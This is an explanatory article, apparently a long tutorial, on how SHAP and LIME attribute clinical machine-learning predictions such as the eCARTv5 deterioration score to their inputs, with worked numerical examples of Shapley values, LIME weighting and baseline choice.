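# Checking SHAP and LIME explanations of clinical machine-learning models by feature ablation

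## What it means for a clinical model to rely on a measurement

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Both give each input an attribution score, which estimates how much that input contributed to a prediction. Medical researchers use the scores to show why a model rates one patient as high-risk, or which measurements matter most across a hospital's patients. The scores can differ from what the model actually depends on. One way to check them is ablation, which means removing an input or group of inputs and measuring what changes.

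Such checks seem to be much rarer than the scores. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgical patients, found that 56 of its studies (29.5%) reported an explanation method. Of those 56, 26 used SHAP and three used an importance measure that works by altering the inputs, as ablation does.

### A model of deterioration on the ward

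A clinical prediction model uses facts from a patient's record to compute a number, most often the probability of some event within a set time. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. eCARTv5 estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its 97 inputs are age, body mass index, vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day, entries by nurses and respiratory therapists, and trends in some of these. Whenever a new observation enters the record, the software computes a new score from 0 to 100. The validation results supported the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.

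eCARTv5 consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A single decision tree is a flowchart. Is the respiratory rate above some cut-off? If so, is the blood pressure below another? Each path ends in a risk, and anyone can follow it. Boosting gives up this readability for accuracy. As Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, explain, the procedure fits one small tree, computes the errors that remain, fits the next tree to those errors, and repeats; the prediction is a weighted sum over all the trees. Heart rate may then turn up in hundreds of trees, at different cut-offs and below different earlier branches, and no single place in the model holds its influence.

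Neural networks are hard to interpret for a related reason. They pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function after each layer. Wright and colleagues count 11,301 adjustable parameters in a network with only ten inputs and two layers of 100 units, and no single parameter represents the effect of heart rate. Churpek's team say their own model is limited by being hard to interpret, and they call for methods that show clinicians which variables drive an individual patient's risk.

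Hospitals accept the opacity of these models because they predict better than simpler scores. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. At 21 hospitals that had supplied no training data, eCARTv5 reached 0.834 and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used points score, reached 0.766. For these models the ranked units are single observations, since each patient receives many scores. In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, boosted trees also outperformed NEWS on external data, with an AUROC of 0.82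 against 0.67.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks observations. At its moderate-risk threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 51.8% of the observations that preceded deterioration, but because deterioration is rare, only 9.0% of the flagged observations preceded it. A high AUROC also doesn't show which inputs produced the ranking, since two models can have the same AUROC to three decimal places and depend on different measurements.

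### Local and global explanations

SHAP and LIME explanations are post hoc, which means they are computed after training and from outside the model's own structure, unlike the coefficients of a logistic regression, which can be read directly. An explanation can be local, covering one patient's prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole cohort. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, match the two to questions a clinician might ask. "Why did this specific patient receive this prediction?" calls for a local method, and "Which variables are most important to the model's predictions?" for a global one.

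The global and local answers can differ for the same model. Wright's group trained a random forest, another ensemble of trees, to predict heart disease from 13 inputs. Globally, the type of chest pain was among the three inputs that reduced accuracy most when shuffled. For one patient with a predicted probability of 66%, the chest-pain entry had a negative attribution score, so it counted towards a lower risk. Neither result is an error, because a cohort-wide ranking doesn't determine how an input affects one patient's prediction.

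### Faithfulness and plausibility

A trained model's reliance on an input is how much its output depends on that input when the model is held fixed. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's reliance on each input, and plausible if it agrees with what a clinician expects, whether or not the model works that way.

Suppose a simple model gives every ward patient a risk of 3%, and adds 20 percentage points if the record holds a lactate result from the past 24 hours, whatever the result was. (Lactate is a blood marker that often rises in shock and severe infection.) A patient with a high lactate of 4.5 mmol/L gets 23%. Any doctor would accept the explanation "high lactate: +20 points", but it is unfaithful to the model, because changing the 4.5 to a normal 1.0 leaves the prediction at 23%. The explanation "lactate test on file: +20 points; lactate value: 0" looks like a clerical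 mistake but describes the model exactly. Real data can hold a similar signal in whether a test was ordered. Churpek and colleagues let lactate values expire after 24 hours because staff tend to order the test only for patients who are already deteriorating.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong because the statistics behind it are unfamiliar. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and from the carbohydrates a patient has just eaten. Carbohydrates receive a negative score because a large meal can account for a high glucose reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes. A good predictor should therefore lower its estimate. A clinician who rejected the model because the score seemed to show that carbohydrates protect against diabetes would be rejecting a sound inference. To tell this case from a real fault, the clinician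 needs to know how meals, glucose and diabetes affect one another, which the score doesn't show.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is probably the more dangerous of the two mismatches. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues this with the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A clinician can make the same mistake and be less likely to notice it, because a sensible explanation doesn't prompt a second look the way an odd one does.

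Some evidence suggests that people choose explanations by plausibility. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the output fitted their prior intuition. In medicine, clinician review is a common way to validate explanations. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) treats this review as necessary for clinical credibility, but not as a replacement for formally assessing an explanation's quality.

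*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. The same point applies to a ward score such as eCARTv5. Anyone with access to the model could compute its output for any set of inputs, but to measure how much the output depends on heart rate, they must still choose which other heart rate to substitute.

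### Four questions inside the word "importance"

An input can be called important in several senses, and reliance is only one of them. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these senses by what would make an input unimportant. Its definitions correspond to four questions, each of which needs a different test.

| Question | In this sense the input does not matter when | Test |
|---|---|---|
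| Does this trained model's output depend on the input? | The output is the same for every value of the input, with the other inputs held fixed | Change the input and run the same model again |
| Does the input carry information about the outcome? | Input and outcome are statistically independent | Measure the association in patient data |
| Could another model do as well without it? | The lowest error achievable without the input equals the lowest achievable with it | Train again without the input and compare the errors on new patients |
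| Would changing it change the patient's outcome? | The outcome has the same distribution whatever value an intervention sets | Run a randomised trial, or use an observational design that can stand in for one |

Delivered oxygen, the oxygen concentration in the gas a patient breathes, is among the top four inputs in eCARTv5's published importance plot. The model's output very likely depends on it, and it carries information, since sicker patients need more oxygen. A model without it might do nearly as well if respiratory rate and other signs carry the same information, but the plot can't show whether it would. Turning the oxygen down might improve the score but harm the patient. The plot shows how much the splits on each variable improved the fit during training, averaged over all the trees. According to Raskutti and colleagues, importance measures of this kind do not target any single notion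 of relevance, so the plot can't be used to answer any of the four questions cleanly.

Different definitions of reliance can give different answers, even for simple models. Suppose two devices record the same heart rate, so x₁ = x₂, and the model averages them, so f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. The output depends on both inputs, because changing either one alone changes f. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. Either device could still be removed, because a model using only the other would predict equally well. If the model is instead f = x₂, it ignores x₁, although x₁ carries just as much information as before.

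An input can be informative on its own or only in combination with others. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when one of two independent findings is present and the other absent, and each finding is present in half of all patients. Neither finding alone predicts the outcome better than chance, but together they predict it perfectly. A more familiar case is the reverse, where a noisy copy of another measurement is informative by itself but adds nothing once the original is known. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with a panel of biomarkers who may want to know which ones are associated with the disease, whether a given one is strictly necessary for the best prediction, or whether some particular set could replace it. They hold that no single importance score can be used to answer more than one of these questions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, adds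 that scores based on prediction error depend on how the analyst disturbs the input, so they are not generic measures of statistical dependence.

Whether a model can do without an input depends on the kind of model. Suppose the outcome is the square of x₁, and the inputs are x₁ and its square. The square adds no information to x₁, but a linear model fails without it, while a more flexible model can recover it from x₁. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) concludes that training twice, with and without an input, compares two models and so does not measure how much either model relies on that input.

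Fisher and colleagues measure a single model's reliance on an input by dividing its average error after the input is scrambled by its error before. A value of 2 means that the error doubles, and 1 that it doesn't change. The ratio measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the input, which is narrower than whether its output does. If a model has fitted pure noise, its output changes with the noise, but swapping the noise values between patients leaves the average error unchanged, so the ratio is 1. Fisher and colleagues also compute the range of the ratio over all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. If even the top of the range is low, the input can be dropped with little loss of accuracy. A high bottom means that every good model in the class relies heavily on the input. The range is hard to compute for complex models. *The Rashomon Importance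 Distribution* (2023) reports that decision trees were the only non-linear models for which software at the time could list the full set of near-optimal models.

The causal question differs most from the others. If a drug acts on the outcome only through blood pressure, a model that already has the blood pressure gains nothing from the drug record, yet stopping the drug would still affect the patient's outcome. A model can also rely on a feature whose association with the outcome does not reflect its effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a risk model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications, because such patients typically received more aggressive care. Raskutti's group prove that random assignment would remove the difference between association and effect under standard conditions, but asthma and oxygen needs are not assigned at random.

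Readers easily confuse these questions. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in blood pressure would change the predicted outcome. That question is about the model, but it sounds almost exactly like one about the patient. They argue that whoever supplies an explanation should state which conclusions it supports, because explanations often don't mean what people intuitively expect.

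### Why hospital data blur the questions

Clinical measurements are correlated. An infection can raise heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature at once, and eCARTv5 uses both vital signs and their trends. Such inputs are redundant, meaning that two or more carry the same information and one can replace another. Training may then produce any of several models that rely on these inputs to different degrees but are about equally accurate, so a model's reliance on one vital sign can be partly due to chance.

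Whether a value is missing also depends on how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes the same pattern in recent data. Testing becomes more frequent as disease worsens, and doctors often order tests on suspicion. That study's prediction model could still detect some of the pattern after missing values were filled in with estimates. Asking whether a model relies on lactate therefore means asking both whether it uses the measured value and whether it uses the fact that the test was done.

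The amount of missing data also differs between hospitals. One of the three health systems that validated eCARTv5 had more missing respiratory-rate trends than the others. It also had the lowest AUROC (0.807, against 0.861 and 0.872), though other differences between the systems may explain that.

Many inputs record what staff did or thought. Among eCARTv5's inputs, delivered oxygen is a treatment, and the Braden scale is a nurse's rating of the risk of pressure sores. Part of the outcome, transfer to intensive care, is also a staff decision. Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones, so some of the model's accuracy may come from predicting transfers that staff had already planned.

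## How SHAP and LIME compute their scores

SHAP and LIME both approximate a model's prediction for one patient as a starting value plus one term per input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this sum as g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …. Here φ₀ is the starting value, and every other φ is the attribution score for one input. Each z is 1 when the model receives the patient's own value for that input and 0 when that value is absent. SHAP and LIME choose the φs differently.

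A two-input model is enough to show the difference. Suppose that

risk = 0.10 + 0.30·L + 0.20·L·H,

where L is 1 if the patient's lactate is high and H is 1 if the blood pressure is low. Low blood pressure raises the risk only in patients who also have high lactate. Our patient has both findings and a risk of 0.60. A reference patient, whose values stand in for anything switched off, has neither finding and a risk of 0.10. The difference to explain is 0.50. Of this, 0.30 plainly belongs to lactate, but the other 0.20 appears only when both findings are present, and the model itself doesn't determine how to divide it.

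### The Shapley formula

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The rule is to add the inputs one at a time, credit each with the resulting change in output, and average each input's credits over every possible order.

The two features in the example can be added in either order. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.40, and adding blood pressure then raises it to 0.60, so lactate contributes 0.30 and blood pressure 0.20. Adding blood pressure first leaves the risk at 0.10, and adding lactate then raises it to 0.60, so blood pressure contributes 0 and lactate 0.50. The average contributions are 0.40 for lactate and 0.10 for blood pressure.

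For M inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every set S of inputs, called a coalition, that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are switched on, so the difference is what input i adds to that coalition. The weight w(S) is the share of all M! orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The inputs before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-input coalitions and 1/3 for the pair, and they add up to 1.

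Most models can't run with an input missing, so v(S) is usually the model's average output over substitute values from a background dataset of reference patients. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined v(S) as the expected output given the values of the inputs in S, which is conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP fills in the absent inputs independently of the known ones, and the two can give different scores.

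For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's coefficient for input i. An input with a large coefficient therefore scores zero for a patient whose value is average. This is one reason not to read a patient's SHAP score as a regression coefficient.

### The properties that single it out

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties.

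- **Local accuracy:** φ₀ and the scores add up to the model's output for this patient. Since φ₀ is the average prediction, the scores sum to the prediction minus the average. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 15% risk where the average is 10%: age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1.
- **Missingness:** an input that is already absent gets a score of zero. In a later version of the theorem, this becomes a requirement that an input which changes v(S) for no coalition gets zero.
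- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the input's score must not fall.

They prove that, among explanations of the additive form above, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only for a fixed v, which the theorem does not specify. Two analysts can therefore explain the same prediction with different background data, satisfy all three properties and report different scores.

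Consistency is the least obvious of the three. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate it with two decision trees. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to that output whenever there is a cough, so it depends more on cough. An older method, named after Ando Saabas, follows the tree from the top and credits each input with the change in average output at its split. If all four combinations of findings are equally common, a patient with both gets a cough score of 40 in model A, which splits on fever first, but only 25 in model B, which splits on cough first. The Shapley score for cough rises from 30 in A to 35 in B, in line with B's greater dependence on cough.

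eCARTv5's importance plot uses gain, a split-based measure that fails in the same way. A variable could therefore drop in the plot even as the model came to depend on it more.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This supports the plausibility of the scores but not their faithfulness, since a method could match people's intuitions about a simple tree and still misdescribe a complicated model.

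Local accuracy holds on whatever scale the analyst chooses for the model's output. For boosted trees, this is often log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) rather than probability. A score of +1 on the log-odds scale raises a risk of 2% to about 5%, but a risk of 50% to about 73%, so a reader needs to know the scale to judge whether a score of 0.3 is large. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, note that there is no simple way to convert exact Shapley values between the two scales.

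### LIME, step by step

LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to one patient's, rather than averaging over feature orders as SHAP does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate the result in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

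1. Describe the patient by a set of on/off switches, one for each finding (or each word, if the input is text).
2. Create N altered versions of the patient by switching off random subsets of the findings.
3. Run the original model on each version and record its output.
4. Give each version a weight according to its closeness to the patient. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the patient and σ is the kernel width. A small σ means that distant versions hardly count.
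5. Choose at most K findings with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit a linear model to those K by weighted least squares.
6. Read the coefficients of this linear model as the attribution scores.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the squared error between g and the original model f, weighted by closeness (π). Ω is a complexity penalty, which here rules out any g with more than K non-zero coefficients.

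Most clinical data are tables of continuous measurements, which the standard LIME software handles differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the software's default behaviour. The software divides each input's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a sample (an altered patient), it picks a bin at random for every input, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. An input's switch is on if the new value falls in the same bin as the patient's original value. Each switch that is off multiplies the sample's weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width in this version.

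A LIME score for lactate therefore describes the effect of lactate being in the patient's bin rather than in another. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with many samples, the explanation depends only on the bins into which the patient's values fall. Suppose the top lactate bin starts at 2.5 mmol/L. A patient with a lactate of 3 and one with a lactate of 12 get the same scores if their other inputs also fall in the same bins, even if the model predicts very different risks for them. A patient whose value moves just across a bin boundary can get a completely different explanation.

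The user has at least five settings to choose: the number of samples N, the kernel width, the distance measure, the maximum number of inputs K, and the representation (the switches or bins). Too few samples leave random noise in the coefficients, which is one source of the instability that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) investigates. A small K makes the explanation readable, but inputs outside the top K get no score. The kernel width is harder to set because it has no obviously correct value. Garreau and von Luxburg call it the method's main free parameter and show that a coefficient can cancel to zero at some widths. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), concludes that users shouldn't rely much on the exact size of the coefficients.

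The evidence on whether LIME finds the right inputs is mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, and they knew which words those were. LIME recovered over 90% of them, but the experiment didn't test the sizes of their scores. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's scores for a linear model are proportional to its coefficients, and that unused inputs get zero apart from sampling noise. For tree models, however, they found artefacts that could mislead a user, which is worrying for medicine, where boosted trees are common.

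### The same patient under different weights

The lactate model has only four on/off combinations, so a simplified LIME can use all of them and needs no random sampling, bins or lasso. The table gives the model's output for each combination and the combination's weight under three schemes. The third column weights every combination equally. In the fourth, each switched-off finding multiplies the weight by 0.25, which corresponds to a width ν of about 0.6 in the tabular software. The last column gives the weights that reproduce SHAP.

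| Findings switched on | Model's risk | Equal weights | Factor of 0.25 | SHAP's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate and blood pressure | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Lactate only | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 1 | 0.0625 | infinite |

Fitting a straight-line model g = φ₀ + φ_L·L + φ_H·H to these four points by weighted least squares gives the following.

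| Weighting | Lactate score | Blood-pressure score | Starting value φ₀ | Fitted risk for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Factor of 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.16 | −0.028 | 0.592 |
| SHAP's | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the lactate coefficient is the average effect of switching lactate on, which is 0.30 when blood pressure is off and 0.50 when it is on, giving 0.40. The corresponding effects for blood pressure are 0 and 0.20, which average 0.10. With the factor of 0.25, combinations near the patient carry most of the weight. Lactate is on in 80% of the total weight, so the blood-pressure coefficient is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Blood pressure is also on in 80% of the weight, so the lactate coefficient is 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.46.

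Every row uses the same model and the same patient, so the change in weighting alone has raised the blood-pressure score by more than half. If the factor shrinks further towards zero, the scores approach 0.50 and 0.20, which are the drops in risk from switching off each finding alone. All of these scores are correct, but they summarise the same interaction over different neighbourhoods. Readers therefore cannot fully interpret a paper's LIME scores unless it also reports the kernel width.

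The straight line also does not match the patient's actual risk of 0.60 in either LIME row. LIME does not require local accuracy, so its scores need not sum to the prediction minus the reference. With the factor of 0.25, they sum to 0.62, although that difference is 0.50.

Padmanabhan's team compared the two methods on real data. They trained a random forest on a heart-disease dataset and used both methods to explain its prediction for one randomly selected patient. In the SHAP explanation, the type of chest pain had the largest negative score, −0.15. In the LIME explanation, it scored only −0.02, and the absence of angina during exercise had the largest negative score, −0.13. Both methods gave a positive score to the slope of the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram (+0.14 and +0.19). A clinician's idea of why the predicted risk was low would depend on which plot they saw, and the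 plots alone can't show which idea is closer to the model.

### KernelSHAP: LIME with a particular weighting

The last row of the results shows that a weighted regression can produce Shapley values. This matters because applying the formula directly requires a separate average over the background data for every coalition of inputs, and M inputs have 2^M coalitions. The heart-disease model of Wright and colleagues has 13 inputs, which give 8,192 coalitions. eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, which give about 1.6 × 10²⁹ coalitions, too many for any computer to evaluate one by one.

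KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way round the problem. They proved that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty, uses squared error, and gives a coalition S the weight

(M − 1) / (C · |S| · (M − |S|)),

where C is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The weight is infinite when every input is on or every input is off, because the denominator is then zero. In practice this means that the fitted line must pass exactly through the patient's prediction and through the starting value, which is how KernelSHAP secures local accuracy.

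In the two-finding example, those two constraints force the scores to sum to 0.50. The two remaining combinations give 0.30 for lactate alone and 0 for blood pressure alone, which leaves 0.20 unaccounted for. Because these two combinations have equal weights, least squares splits the 0.20 equally, so lactate scores 0.40 and blood pressure scores 0.10.

When a model has many inputs, KernelSHAP runs it on a sample of coalitions and fits the regression to the results. The scores are then estimates with sampling noise. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. The user has to choose the number of coalitions and the background patients.

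KernelSHAP's weights aren't local in LIME's sense. With ten inputs, a coalition with nine switched on has a weight of 0.1, but so does a coalition with only one switched on, which barely resembles the patient. A coalition with five on has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as more inputs are switched off. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's usual choices as heuristic and show that they don't recover the Shapley values in general, and so violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

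SHAP and equal-weight LIME agree in the table only because there are two inputs. If three findings raise the risk by 0.12 when all three are present, and otherwise have no effect, SHAP gives each finding 0.04, a third of the rise. LIME with equal weights over the eight combinations gives each 0.03, a quarter of the rise, because a finding changes the risk only when the other two are present, which is the case in a quarter of the combinations.

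Sampling is still slow for large cohorts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, so they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task instead. They call both methods computationally infeasible for such models. That seems right for a whole cohort, but KernelSHAP's 300 hours is about eight seconds per prediction, which might be acceptable for a single patient on a ward.

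### TreeSHAP: exact scores for trees

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues presented in 2018, is a much faster method for decision trees. It computes v(S) by working down the tree from the top. When a split is on an input in S, it follows the patient's branch. When a split is on an input outside S, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training patients who went down each. In model A above, if S contains fever but not cough, TreeSHAP follows the patient's fever branch and then averages 80 and 0, so v(S) is 40.

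TreeSHAP handles all coalitions in one pass, which avoids the exponential time needed to repeat this walk for each one. As it descends, it tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach each branch, because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to add the leaf's contribution to every input's score. For an ensemble of trees, it sums the scores from the individual trees.

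The running time falls from the order of T·L·2^M to the order of T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, M the number of inputs and D the greatest depth, so it no longer grows exponentially with M. Explaining a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds. For comparison, Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise scores for their kidney-disease data, which had 333 inputs and 10,745 patient visits.

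Differences between SHAP algorithms explain an apparent conflict over speed. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, write that LIME is much faster than SHAP, especially for tree-based models. That fits Fan's timings for KernelSHAP on neural networks. It is hard to reconcile with TreeSHAP's speed, since Ribeiro's group reported just under three seconds for LIME on a forest of 1,000 trees. The timings come from different computers and models, so they aren't directly comparable, but "SHAP" in a methods section can refer to algorithms whose running times differ by orders of magnitude.

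TreeSHAP's scores contain no sampling noise, but they are exact only for a particular value function v. The default walk through the trees approximates conditional SHAP, while an option in the same software treats the inputs as independent and averages over background patients. The two methods can give different scores.

The 2018 paper also introduces SHAP interaction values, which separate an input's own effect from its joint effect with another input. For the lactate model, they are 0.30 for lactate alone, 0 for blood pressure alone and 0.20 for the pair. These values recover the original equation, whereas the ordinary scores of 0.40 and 0.10 do not show that low blood pressure has no effect without high lactate.

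An ordinary SHAP score can even be positive for a feature whose removal would raise the model's output. In one of Lundberg and Lee's test cases, a patient's sickness score is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a SHAP score of +1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. Yet removing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

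### From one patient to a ranking

Everything so far concerns a single prediction. To rank inputs over a cohort, researchers usually compute the SHAP scores for every patient, drop the signs and take the mean for each input:

importance of input j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ|, summed over the n patients.

Without the absolute values, the scores for high and low readings would offset each other. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's signed scores average exactly zero over the background patients, no matter how strongly the model depends on that input.

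An input's mean absolute score depends on both the size of its effect and how many patients it affects. Suppose one input shifts every patient's risk by 0.01, and another shifts the risk of only one patient in a hundred, by 0.50. Their mean absolute scores are 0.01 and 0.005, so the second ranks lower despite its large effect on a few patients. Lundberg's group found this pattern in a model of mortality among 14,407 people in a US health survey, where many medical measurements had little effect on most people and a very large effect on a few. The group recommends a summary (beeswarm) plot, which draws one dot per patient for each input and so keeps the rare large scores visible.

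Ribeiro's original LIME paper includes a global summary, although Salih and colleagues describe LIME as purely local, in contrast to SHAP. The summary method scores each input by the square root of its summed absolute coefficients, then selects a few cases whose explanations together cover the highest-scoring inputs. The user reads these explanations instead of a single bar chart. They preserve more detail but are harder to print in a paper.

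A global ranking also applies only to the trained model it was computed from. Salih's team trained four kinds of model to detect past heart attacks in 1,500 participants of UK Biobank, a large British health study, using the same ten inputs. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index last in the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh in the support vector machine and third in the boosted trees. The third-place ranking shows that the boosted trees' output varied with body mass index, but it does not establish that the index is a leading predictor of heart attacks.

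The mean absolute score uses the model's outputs and not the patients' actual outcomes, so it also does not measure how much an input helps the model predict correctly. An input can rank high even when the model has fitted pure noise in it.

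## Choosing what stands in for an absent measurement

SHAP and LIME score an input using the model's output without it, but most models can't run with an input missing. Some accept a code for "missing". In hospital data, however, the absence of a test is informative, so using the code can systematically shift predictions, an effect known as missingness bias. The usual solution is to substitute another value, and the choice of substitute can determine which measurement the prediction is attributed to.

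### Three kinds of substitute

Let f be the model, x the patient's values, S the set of known inputs and S̄ the set of absent ones. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline b, a single reference patient who supplies every absent value:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄)

The lactate example in the previous section used this version, with a reference patient who had neither finding.

Interventional SHAP uses a whole set of reference patients, the background data. The software takes one background patient, overwrites the known inputs with the values of the patient under study and runs the model. It repeats this for every background patient and averages the results:

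v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

Conditional SHAP averages only over patients who share the known values, so the absent inputs stay in keeping with them:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that other papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational". If all inputs are independent, the two versions give the same scores.

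Interventional SHAP breaks the link between known and absent inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that it still keeps the links among the absent inputs, because they all come from the same background patient. A further variant breaks those links too by drawing each absent input from a different patient. Tabular LIME also draws its inputs separately. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this SHAP variant the clearest of those they saw, although it produces even more unrealistic combinations.

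### One patient, two explanations

Suppose a model predicts

risk = 0.10 + 0.50·(high creatinine).

Creatinine and urea are blood markers of kidney function. In this hospital, half of the patients have high levels of both, and the other half have high levels of neither. The software receives both measurements, but the model doesn't use urea. The risk is 0.60 for a patient with both findings and 0.35 on average.

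| Known inputs | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Creatinine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Urea | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when urea alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws creatinine from all patients, half of whom have a high value, so the output stays at 0.35. Conditional SHAP draws creatinine only from patients with high urea, all of whom have high creatinine, so the output is 0.60.

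Each input's score is the average of what it adds across the two orders. In the interventional version, creatinine adds 0.25 in either order and urea adds nothing, so they score 0.25 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.125. A fixed baseline with neither finding would give creatinine 0.50 and urea 0. All three calculations are correct, but researchers disagree about which result should be called an explanation.

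### Which inputs does the model use?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, then used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should be defined with the interventional formula instead. They distinguish a patient's true creatinine from the number that enters the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, and changing one number leaves the others unchanged. The absent inputs should therefore keep their ordinary distribution, whatever the known inputs are. This argument does not depend on how creatinine and urea affect each other in the body.

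The argument seems right for a reader who wants to know how much the model relies on each input. A hospital could stop sending urea results to the model without changing any prediction, but a urea score of 0.125 would suggest that some predictions would change.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model to predict disease progression in 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven, which can happen whenever inputs are correlated. Someone checking that a model ignores a forbidden input could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

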